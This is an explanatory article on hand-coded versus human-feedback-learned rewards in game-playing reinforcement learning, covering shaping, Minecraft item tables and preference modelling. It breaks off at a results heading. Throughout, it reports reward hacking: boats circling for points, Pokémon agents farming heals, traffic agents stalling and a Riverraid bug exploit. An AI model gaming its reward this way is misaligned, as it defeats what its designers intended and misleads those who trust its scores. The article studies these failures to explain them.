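# Learned reward models trained on human feedback versus hand-coded rewards in game environments

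## What are the two ways of giving a game-playing agent a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Researchers have used it to build agents that beat strong human players at Go and the video game Dota 2. The reward can come from two sources. A programmer can write rules that compute it, such as one point for every coin collected, or people can watch the agent and judge its play, and a neural network can learn from their judgements to produce the number. The learning algorithm works the same way in both cases, trying to make this number, the training reward, as large as possible. The two sources differ in what the reward can depend on, their cost, and the ways they fail.

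### Reinforcement learning in a small game

In a simple example game, a piece starts in one corner of a five-by-five board, the exit is in the opposite corner, and a coin lies on the way, three moves from the start. At each step the agent receives an observation (here, a picture of the board) and takes an action (moving the piece up, down, left or right). The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the game, which here ends when the piece reaches the exit or after fifty moves.

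Suppose the programmer sets a reward of 1 for the coin and 5 for the exit. The return is the total reward over the episode. A piece that takes the coin on move 3 and leaves on move 8 has a return of 6, and so does a piece that takes the coin on move 3, wanders about and leaves on move 20. To tell the two apart, most algorithms discount later rewards. They multiply each reward by a factor γ, a little below 1, once for every step of delay, so that the return becomes

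r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.81 + 2.39 = 3.20 and the detour 0.81 + 0.68 = 1.49. Real systems discount future rewards less. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) used γ = 0.997 for its agent DreamerV3, at which a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its value.

The game or the policy can involve randomness, so the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average return over many episodes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a case of maximising expected utility, a principle from decision theory. The algorithm typically starts with a policy that moves more or less at random, plays many episodes, and raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than usual, so it can reinforce only behaviour that the policy has already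 tried.

The designer's intended goal, the training reward and the policy's learned goal are easy to confuse. The intended goal is what the designer wants, perhaps "get out quickly, and take the coin if it is on the way". The training reward is a number that stands in for that goal. The learned goal is the one the trained policy ends up with, and it shows in the policy's behaviour in new situations. If the exit was in the same corner in every training game, the policy may have learned to head for that corner, and it will go there even when the exit has moved.

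### Rewards written as code

A hand-coded reward is a training reward computed by rules that a programmer wrote, usually from quantities inside the game such as the score or match result. The training program can read those quantities only after someone connects it to the game. *Pixels to Play* (2025), which presents a model for playing many 3D games, gives this requirement as the reason reinforcement learning typically produces agents for a single game.

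In open-ended games that have no useful score, programmers often write achievement rewards, which give the agent a fixed number of points when the game registers a listed event and nothing for anything else. In Minecraft, a game of mining and building in an endless world of blocks, DreamerV3 received one point for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, once per episode. As Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues note in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, the agent therefore has no incentive to pick up a second diamond.

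### Rewards fitted to human judgement

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to output a reward for observed behaviour. Often, people watch two short clips of play and mark the better one, and each choice is called a preference label. On the small board, one clip might show the piece walking straight to the exit and the other might show it bumping into a wall. With enough labels, the network learns to assign higher total rewards to the kinds of clips people prefer. It then replaces the programmer's rules and outputs a reward at every step of play.

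Training a network to supply the reward saves human time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied the method to Atari games, notes that such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too many for people to supply the reward directly.

The term "reward model" can also mean a network that predicts hand-coded rewards, which can cause confusion. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, use it for the part of their Minecraft agent, Dreamer 4, that predicts rewards derived from events in recorded games. A programmer still decides which events are rewarded, and nobody judges any behaviour, so Dreamer 4's reward is hand-coded.

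A fitted reward can be richer than a coded one because it can depend on features of behaviour that nobody listed, while a coded reward depends only on the quantities its programmer chose to include. A reward model takes the image as input, so anything visible that raters respond to can change the reward, even if no rater could describe it. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, and an agent in the Atari racing game Enduro to keep level with other cars. They thought it unclear how anyone would write a reward for either. The difficulty is even clearer when the goal is given in language. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request "to set a cup down near you". A reward for this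 has to handle all the ways of phrasing the request and carrying it out, as well as the vagueness of "near", while ignoring the colour of the cup.

A learned reward can depend only on what its network receives. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues gave the network the last four observations, so earlier events could not affect the reward. Abramson and colleagues gave theirs the whole sequence of images and dialogue so far. A learned reward is also limited by what the raters can see. The standard coded rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque, though a programmer can read it directly from the simulator.

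Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the training reward in a way the designers did not want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that both learned and hand-coded rewards can be hacked because each is a proxy for the intended goal.

Suppose that on the small board the coin reappears whenever the piece steps off its square. A piece that steps on and off for the whole episode collects 24 coins and never leaves, for a discounted return of 4.24 against 3.20 for walking out. A reward model could fail similarly. If the piece was near the exit in every clip that raters preferred, the network may give high rewards for hovering beside it. According to *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which a proxy is "unhackable" relative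 to the true reward if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected true return. The coin rule fails that test, but it may look sound for a while, since a beginner that learns to fetch the coin is also learning to move towards the exit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern as typical, with the proxy tracking real quality early in training and breaking down once optimisation reaches unfamiliar behaviour.

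### Why games suit the comparison

Many games have a built-in score that experimenters can hide from the agent and then use to grade it. Christiano and colleagues did this with Atari games. The agent learned only from comparisons of clips, and the researchers afterwards plotted the score it had earned. They also hid the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, because these reveal part of the goal. On the small board, an agent that could tell when an episode ended would have a strong hint about the exit.

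A program can also use the score to stand in for a human judge, preferring whichever clip scored higher. Comparing these synthetic labels with real ones gives some idea of how much harm human error does. If a game has no score, experimenters can write tests to serve as one. Abramson and colleagues wrote tasks of the form "put this object next to that one", with code to detect completion, and reserved them for grading the agents they trained on human feedback.

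A score is a good way to grade an agent only to the extent that it captures what the designer wanted. An experiment with a hidden score tests how well a reward model recovers a goal that a programmer has already written down, and a reward model is least necessary for such goals. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this. They had no score for the backflips, so they had to rely on people's opinions of the result.

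### Pretraining on recorded play

With either kind of reward, the agent may know nothing before it receives its first reward, or it may have already learned from recordings of people playing.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action that a human took in the same situation. The training data are pairs of observations and actions, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make the sum of

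−log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

over all the recorded steps as small as possible. Here π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the person took at step t, given everything visible up to then. No reward appears in the formula. If 90 of 100 players went right from a certain square, a well-fitted clone goes right from it nine times in ten. The clone picks up the players' aims along with their mistakes: trained on people who collect coins, it will tend to collect coins, although nothing in its training marked coins as valuable.

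Predictive pretraining is the broader term for any training on large recordings of play, before a reward is used, to predict either actions or future frames. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used a separate network to infer the key presses and mouse movements missing from about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video, then cloned the players' behaviour. Dreamer 4 begins by learning to predict the frames that follow from a player's actions. Both methods are meant to leave reinforcement learning with less to discover by luck. OpenAI, where the VPT team worked, argued that imitating people is likely to be a much more helpful starting point for exploration than acting at random.

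DreamerV3 also learns to predict what will happen next, but it learns from its own play, while it is already receiving rewards, and uses no human recordings. It is therefore an agent without pretraining.

### Four combinations

Since either reward can follow either starting point, there are four kinds of agent.

| | Hand-coded reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Not pretrained** | DreamerV3 | The Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues |
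| **Pretrained on human play** | VPT, after reinforcement learning | The Playhouse agent of Abramson and colleagues |

The Playhouse is a simulated 3D environment in which people give the agent instructions and ask it questions. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) describes another system in the same cell of the table. That system first learns to imitate a large body of human play, then imitates a smaller set of demonstrations, and finally trains on a reward model. This recipe comes from chatbot training and is probably what most people now mean by training an agent on human feedback.

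An agent of that kind and one trained from scratch on coded rewards sit at opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both pretraining and reward. Suppose the agent trained from scratch on coded rewards completes a task in 10% of episodes, and the pretrained agent with a reward model completes it in 70%. If a pretrained agent with the coded reward would also reach 70%, while an agent with a reward model but no pretraining would stay at 10%, then pretraining explains the whole improvement. If those two figures were swapped, the reward model would explain it. If both were 10%, neither change would help without the other. The two observed figures are consistent with all three explanations, and collecting more episodes from the same two agents would not help to choose between them.

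The effects of pretraining and reward type can be separated by changing only one of them at a time. Baker and colleagues gave the same coded item rewards to a randomly initialised policy and a pretrained one, which isolates the effect of pretraining. Abramson and colleagues held the pretraining fixed and trained cloned agents on either a reward model or scripted rewards. Their comparison is a little less clean because scripted rewards existed for only six simple tasks, so the range of tasks changed along with the reward.

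Comparisons between neighbouring cells call for more caution when the cells come from different papers. DreamerV3 and VPT both earned rewards for collecting items on the way to diamonds in Minecraft, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining. DreamerV3 had abstract commands for crafting and a setting that made blocks easier to break, while VPT had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard, dragging items across menus as a human player does. They also used different learning algorithms, and DreamerV3 had thirty minutes per episode, while VPT had ten.

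## How are achievement rewards written by hand, and how do they go wrong?

A programmer who writes a reward for a game decides which events earn points, how many points each earns, and whether the same event can earn points more than once. A poor choice on any of these can produce an agent that gets a high score without playing the game well.

### Choosing which events to reward

The simplest reward depends only on the final outcome, such as 1 for winning a match and 0 for everything else. It stays close to the intended goal because the agent can earn the point only by winning. But an untrained agent may never win, and without any reward it has nothing to learn from. According to Baker and colleagues, a proficient player usually needs more than twenty minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. If only the pickaxe earned points, an untrained agent would almost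 certainly never make one. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse, and one that arrives every few steps dense.

Many games already have a dense reward, the score, so the programmer does not have to design one. But the game's makers designed the score for players who already knew the game's main aim, so it may not reward that aim.

When each milestone is rewarded only once, as in DreamerV3, an agent can't get more reward by endlessly collecting the same item. But some recipes need several copies of an item. A diamond pickaxe, for example, takes three diamonds and two sticks. Rewarding every copy accounts for these recipes, but the programmer must then choose a weight for each item and a limit on how many copies count.

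### An item table for Minecraft

For VPT's reinforcement learning stage, Baker and colleagues chose a diamond pickaxe as the goal and rewarded fifteen items.

| Item | Reward for each | Number rewarded | Value of the full number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 1/20 | 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 | 1 |
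| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 | 2 |
| Torch | 1/8 | 16 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | no limit | 8 for the first three |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit | 8 for the first |

The list of rewarded items was built backwards from the goal, a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. Crafting the pickaxe requires diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to logs. The list also includes coal for fuel, torches for light and a few spare logs, along with an estimate of how many of each item a person would gather on the way.

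Each item has a base value of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on how late in the game a player usually gets it. The programmer divides the base value by the number of copies that count, so items gathered in bulk earn little each. If every plank earned a full point, twenty planks would be worth twenty crafting tables, and the agent might keep making planks and never build the table it needs for its first tools. After the division, a full set of planks is worth as much as one table. The limits on how many copies count stop the agent from chopping wood for the whole episode. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no limit because the researchers wanted the agent to carry on after its first success.

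The rising base values make progress worth more than a complete set of easy items. Everything before the first diamond adds up to 24 points, and three diamonds and a pickaxe add another 16. The weights also make rare successes add more to the average return. If the agent obtains an item in one episode out of forty, that item adds 0.025 if it is worth one point and 0.2 if it is worth eight.

Weights of this size cannot make up for a long delay, though. VPT used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value and one 10,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01%. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. Baker and colleagues therefore still call the reward sparse, although it covers every item in the sequence.

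They also call the reward deceptive in places, because the quickest way to earn one reward can make the next one harder to reach. After making a wooden pickaxe, the agent can get its next reward fastest by digging straight down for cobblestone and leaving its crafting table behind, but it needs a crafting table again to make the stone pickaxe. The list of rewarded items reflected what people expected to be useful, and some items turned out to matter little. The trained agent rarely collected the spare logs, placed the torches or burned the coal.

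### Why repeatable bonuses lead to circling

Item rewards are a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent towards a distant goal. The agent can end up pursuing these rewards instead of the goal, as an invented example of a boat race shows.

The finish line is 60 steps from the start. Crossing it earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 200 steps. To help a beginner, the programmer places ten buoys along the course and gives 3 points each time the boat passes one in the right direction. A boat that finishes the race collects 50 + 10 × 3 = 80 points. A boat that circles the first buoy, passing it every five steps, collects 40 × 3 = 120 points and never finishes. (These totals leave out discounting.)

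The programmer could raise the prize for finishing to 100, so that finishing earns 130 and beats circling. But if someone later extends the episode from 200 steps to 400, circling earns 240 and beats finishing again.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The programmer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s of the game, with higher numbers for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

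F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Moving to a better state earns points and moving back loses them. In the race, Φ could be 3 times the number of buoys between the start and the boat's present position. With γ = 1, passing a buoy still earns 3 points, but a circling boat has to come back across the same line and loses them again.

| Behaviour | Prize for finishing only | With repeatable bonus | With potential-based bonus |
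|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at step 60 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Circle one buoy for 200 steps | 0 | 120 | 0 |

The finisher in the last column has 50 points rather than 80 because the final state has zero potential, so the last step subtracts the 30 points the boat gained on the way.

The same cancellation happens in any game. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

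The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is every later term except the last, so the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot affect because it depends only on where the episode began. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, presents the proof in terms of the value of each action. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The ranking of imperfect policies also stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

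The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it sooner. To speed up learning, Φ has to be a good estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from each state. Ng, Harada and Russell tested the method on small grids where a move succeeded 80% of the time, so they could estimate the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. There is no such formula for the distance to a diamond the agent hasn't seen. The theorem also does not apply to the VPT item rewards, which are not potential-based because an agent keeps its points for a plank after using it up. The limits on rewarded items still prevent endless collecting.

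Shaping rewards that aren't based on a potential have led agents to learn unintended behaviour since at least the 1990s. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

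### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case in a commercial game. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

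DeepMind (2020) describes the target bonuses as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That explains why the boat circled, but there was also no main reward for the shaping to supplement. Potential-based bonuses would have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon but left the boat with little reason to do anything else, so the programmer would also have had to add a reward for finishing.

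OpenAI's example of one agent in one game shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. It also doesn't show what each part of a reward contributes, because the researchers did not vary the reward.

### Testing a shaped reward in Pokémon Red

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, did vary the reward. Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores a large map, trains creatures and fights other trainers. An agent without pretraining played roughly the first fifth of it for the sum of four rewards:

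- 2 points for each completed event, such as a trainer battle or a step in a quest
- 0.005 points for each map position visited for the first time in the episode
- 2.5 points times the fraction of health restored, added up over the agent's creatures
- 0.5 points for each level its creatures have, falling to an eighth of a point per level once the total passes 22

The reduced rate for levels is a precaution, since the agent might otherwise fight easy wild creatures for hours. The health reward has no such protection. Restoring one creature from almost no health to full health earns nearly 2.5 points, more than a step in the story. Losing health carries no penalty, so an agent can gain points by letting its creatures get hurt and then healing them.

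Agents that began with the creature Bulbasaur collected the healing reward repeatedly. In a cave called Mt. Moon, they fought wild Zubats, bat-like creatures that heal themselves by draining their opponent's health. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health back, so the fights went on almost indefinitely and the agent earned reward each time Bulbasaur healed. When Bulbasaur was close to fainting, the agent took it to a healing centre for more reward. In some runs with other starting conditions, the agent stayed near its home town, fought wild creatures there and returned to the player's mother, who heals the player's creatures for free.

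Each version of the agent had one reward removed or changed and was trained five times. The baseline agent starts with a different creature, Squirtle. Brock is the first gym leader, and Cerulean City lies beyond Mt. Moon.

| Version | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Squirtle) | 99% | 85% | 13 |
| No exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Exploration reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
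| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 12 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 1 |
| Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 9 |
| Charmander | 69% | 53% | 26 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 94% | 88% | 3 |

An exploration reward may work only within a narrow range. Without it, the agent visited about 35 positions and completed none of the milestones. When the reward was ten times its normal size, forty new positions were worth as much as an event, and the agent wandered and avoided battles to save steps. The effect of the healing reward is harder to judge. Removing it helped the Bulbasaur and Charmander agents, but the Squirtle agents stopped using healing centres. Players who have used a centre reappear there after a defeat, whereas these agents had to walk back from their home town each time. They beat the second gym leader in 7% of episodes, against 27% for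 the baseline. Results varied a great deal between runs of the same version, so this gap is weak evidence that the reward helped them.

The agent without a level reward completed slightly more milestones than any other version, and its strongest creature reached almost the same level as the baseline's. Winning the battles that counted as events apparently raised levels enough to make the level reward unnecessary.

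Another problem came from discounting, and removing every exploit from the list of rewards would not have fixed it. When the agent could choose its first creature, it always took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Charmander brings the reward for choosing slightly sooner, because reaching Squirtle takes one more button press and reaching Bulbasaur takes two. The battle with Brock comes more than 3,000 steps later, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward that far away counts for very little.

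### More capable agents and flawed rewards

A reward can also seem sound because the agent is not yet good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They chose a true reward to represent the intended goal in each setting, wrote nine flawed versions across the four, and trained agents on those. They then made the agents' neural networks larger, by a factor of 100 in some settings and by as much as 10,000 in others.

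With five of the nine flawed rewards, agents with larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of them, the decline was sudden and came with a new kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short journeys, while the flawed reward favoured a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged their car onto a motorway, slowing the traffic a little. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car made no progress on its journey.

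The evidence for games is weaker than the overall result suggests. The four sudden changes came from the traffic and epidemic simulators, and neither of the flawed Riverraid rewards led to a decline as networks grew. But one of them gave too little weight to smooth flying, and longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The other rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. It mostly worked, but some agents survived by using a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.

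In most of the nine cases, the flawed reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the flaw.

### How designers choose their numbers

Experts mostly arrive at reward values by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 practitioners in which 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, write a reward for a small board game in an hour. In the game, food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again.

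A simple, correct reward gives 1 point for each step without hunger. The available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not match the task in every layout of the board. Most had ranked the situations from best to worst and given each a number, without working out the total over an episode.

One participant gave the agent 1 point for each step it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the four values seems reasonable. When food is nine steps away, the farthest it can be on the smaller board, the agent earns about 2.7 points walking there and perhaps 10 while eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The trip averages about 0.13 points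 a step (3.7 points over 28 steps), while staying at the water hungry earns up to 0.3 a step.

The study also found that people fit rewards to a particular algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easier layouts, 68% had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. Requiring a difference with only one algorithm is a lenient test of overfitting, but a larger computational experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the rewards under each by how well the agents did the task. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 means identical order).

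If a team tunes a hand-coded reward using one algorithm and then compares it with a second algorithm on the same reward, the second may do worse only because the reward does not suit it. The evidence for this effect comes from one simple game, so its size in Minecraft or Atari is unknown.

### Survival in Minecraft

A hand-written reward can fail when it leaves out something the agent needs. A later Minecraft experiment rewarded an agent for collecting materials but not for staying alive. It started from the VPT agent that had already learned to make diamond pickaxes, and gave it 1 point for common materials such as dirt, 5 for coal and similar items, and 25 for rarer ones. The experimenters hoped the agent would learn to eat, build shelters and avoid monsters, because a dead agent can't collect anything. It gathered materials well but kept dying from hunger or at night. Staying alive would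 have earned it much more reward, but it never found the long series of actions it needed to learn this.

A second reward targeted survival directly. The agent lost 300 points for dying and 2 for each unit of damage, and gained 100 for discovering a new type of terrain, 2 for each new patch of ground and 0.0002 for every step alive. At twenty steps a second, surviving a full Minecraft day earned under 5 points, so nearly all of the positive reward came from exploring. The experimenters saw the agent get better at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters. They had also started 70% of episodes at night, because an agent that died in the dark usually restarted in daylight and got little practice at surviving the night. That change may have contributed as much to the improvement as the reward did, and the experimenters did not evaluate the agent's failures systematically.

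They also tried to teach the agent to make an iron sword in five stages, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step and 50 for dying. Before discounting, the penalty for 500 steps (25 seconds) without progress equals the penalty for dying. If death ends the episode, an agent that cannot make progress gets the best score by dying quickly. The experimenters did not report this behaviour. They found that their agents either kept to their old habits or wandered about, and attributed this to goals left over from VPT's training. But each stage lasted only 10,000 game steps in ten copies of the game, so too little training could also explain the failure.

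### How far a coded reward can be repaired

Defenders of hand-coded rewards can reply that all these faults are open to inspection, since a programmer can read the rules, test them and change a line. The healing exploit in Pokémon Red arises because the formula rewards health gained and ignores health lost. Subtracting lost health at the same rate would remove most of the incentive. Pleines and colleagues could test what each reward did by switching it off, because each was a separate term.

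Reading the reward code can miss faults. A rule shows what the agent earns at one step, but the agent maximises the total over thousands of steps. Only about 30% of the participants in the food-and-water study mentioned this difference. Some faults are also outside the reward code. Reading the Riverraid rule for surviving without shooting would not have revealed the frozen plane, because a bug in the simulator caused it.

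Testing a reward works best in small games. Booth and colleagues could calculate the best policy for each submitted reward and compare it with the correct one, which nobody can do for Minecraft. The usual substitute is a second measure that the agent never sees. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) used one to test two standard algorithms on small boards. In the games with a misspecified reward, both algorithms scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden measure. This method catches a bad reward only if the designer can write down the hidden measure, and only for the agents tested. Squirtle agents mostly ignored the healing exploit in Pokémon Red, so a team that tested only them could have judged the reward safe.

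Repairs also tend to go on for a long time. Pleines and colleagues never got an agent to the third gym, which lies behind a tree that the player must learn to cut down. They thought teaching the agent to do this would need another reward, which might bring new exploits. Later agents for the same game still got stuck in loops and pressed menu buttons to no purpose. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) added several layers of rules against this, along with a dense reward, for tasks as early as leaving the player's house and winning the first battle.

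Repairing a hand-written reward is most justified when the goal is easy to state, the game is small or easy to measure, and someone watches the agent play after each change. OpenAI suggested that very little human feedback might have been enough to stop the boat going round in circles.

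## How is a reward learned from human comparisons?

Most work on learning a reward from comparisons follows the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits their paper with introducing the approach now known by that name (RLHF), although earlier systems had also trained agents on human judgement. In TAMER, for example, a person scored the agent's actions one after another, and a model learned to predict the scores. The 2017 paper's main advance was scale. Earlier experiments used much simpler tasks or relied on features picked by a programmer, while the paper's Atari agents learned from the images on the screen.

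### The training loop

The method trains a policy and a reward model at the same time. Both begin with random settings, and training repeats five steps:

1. The policy plays the game, and the training program records it.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. An Atari clip covers 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds.
3. The person marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
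4. The program refits the reward model to the answers.
5. The policy trains on the rewards that the model outputs, and its new play supplies the next clips.

The steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps playing while people answer. For Atari, the first 500 comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. The reward model trained on these before the policy began to learn, because a policy that trains on a random reward may learn behaviour it can't unlearn later. The rate of new labels then halved over the first 5 million steps and fell to about an eleventh of its starting value by the end of training, at 50 million steps. The reward model used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new kinds of behaviour carried enough weight.

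A full run used 5,500 human labels. Each label compared two clips of 25 steps, so the labels covered at most 275,000 steps, about half a percent of what the agent played. The reward model has to estimate rewards for the remaining steps, including situations that no early clip contained. In Pong, for example, an agent that has just learned to return the ball gets into long rallies that an untrained agent never reaches. Labels collected later train the reward model on these new situations, and agents whose labels all came from the start of training did poorly.

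The labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They first played the game for five minutes, then chose the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what the clips showed. They also received a short guide to each game, which largely restated what the game rewards or punishes. The guide to BeamRider, a shooting game, described hitting enemy ships as good and getting shot as very bad.

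### From choices to rewards

A person's answer says which clip is better but gives no number. To get from one to the other, the method assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and that they choose it more reliably when the difference is large. Let R(A) be the sum of the model's rewards over every step of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

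P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to get scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on the same principle, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the model's rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73 because only the difference matters, and equal totals give 0.5.

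Training then adjusts the reward model to make the real answers as probable as possible. Let μ be 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. The program minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −[μ log P(A preferred) + (1 − μ) log P(B preferred)]

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is P(A preferred) − μ, which is −0.27 for A, the expected answer, and 0.73 for B, the surprising one. Training on the expected answer therefore raises R(A) a little, while training on the surprising answer lowers it by nearly three times as much.

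People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The formula alone gives such mistakes almost no probability, so one of them could distort the whole model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × P + 0.05. The 0.73 in the example becomes 0.71. The change matters more when the clips' totals are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the person picks the lower clip, the loss is 10 without the change and 3 with it.

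Nobody marks which moment of a clip earned the preference, so this can be inferred only by comparing many clips. Preferred Pong clips differ in most respects, but many of them show the ball going past the opponent's paddle, so a network that gives a high reward to that image can fit many of the comparisons. With few labels, other reward functions fit just as well. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain the order of the clips but do not determine a unique reward for each step.

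### Keeping the learned reward usable

The 2017 method trained an ensemble of three reward models on the same task and gave the policy the average of their outputs. Each model learned from its own random resample of the labels. The method held back about 37% of the labels from each model for testing, and used the results to strengthen or relax a penalty on large network weights. Without this penalty, a network trained on only a few thousand labels can memorise them.

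The ensemble also helped choose which pairs to show the person. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the person's answer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of winning, a label will show at least one of them to be wrong. If they give it 80%, 80% and 75%, the label will probably change them little. This method worked unevenly, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

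The rewards also need normalising. Adding 5 to every step's reward raises both clips' totals equally and leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the zero point. They also provide little information about the scale. If people never contradicted themselves, doubling all the rewards would improve the fit. But reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to scale, so the program shifted the rewards to an average of zero and, for Atari, set their standard deviation to 0.05.

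The agent could not see lost lives or the ends of games, so it treated each run as one continuous episode. The researchers painted over the score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro because these also gave clues about the goal. A continuous episode also suits a reward with an arbitrary zero point. If an agent can end its episode, adding a constant to every reward makes longer games more attractive, and subtracting one does the opposite. In an endless episode, every policy receives the same constant.

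### Results on seven Atari games

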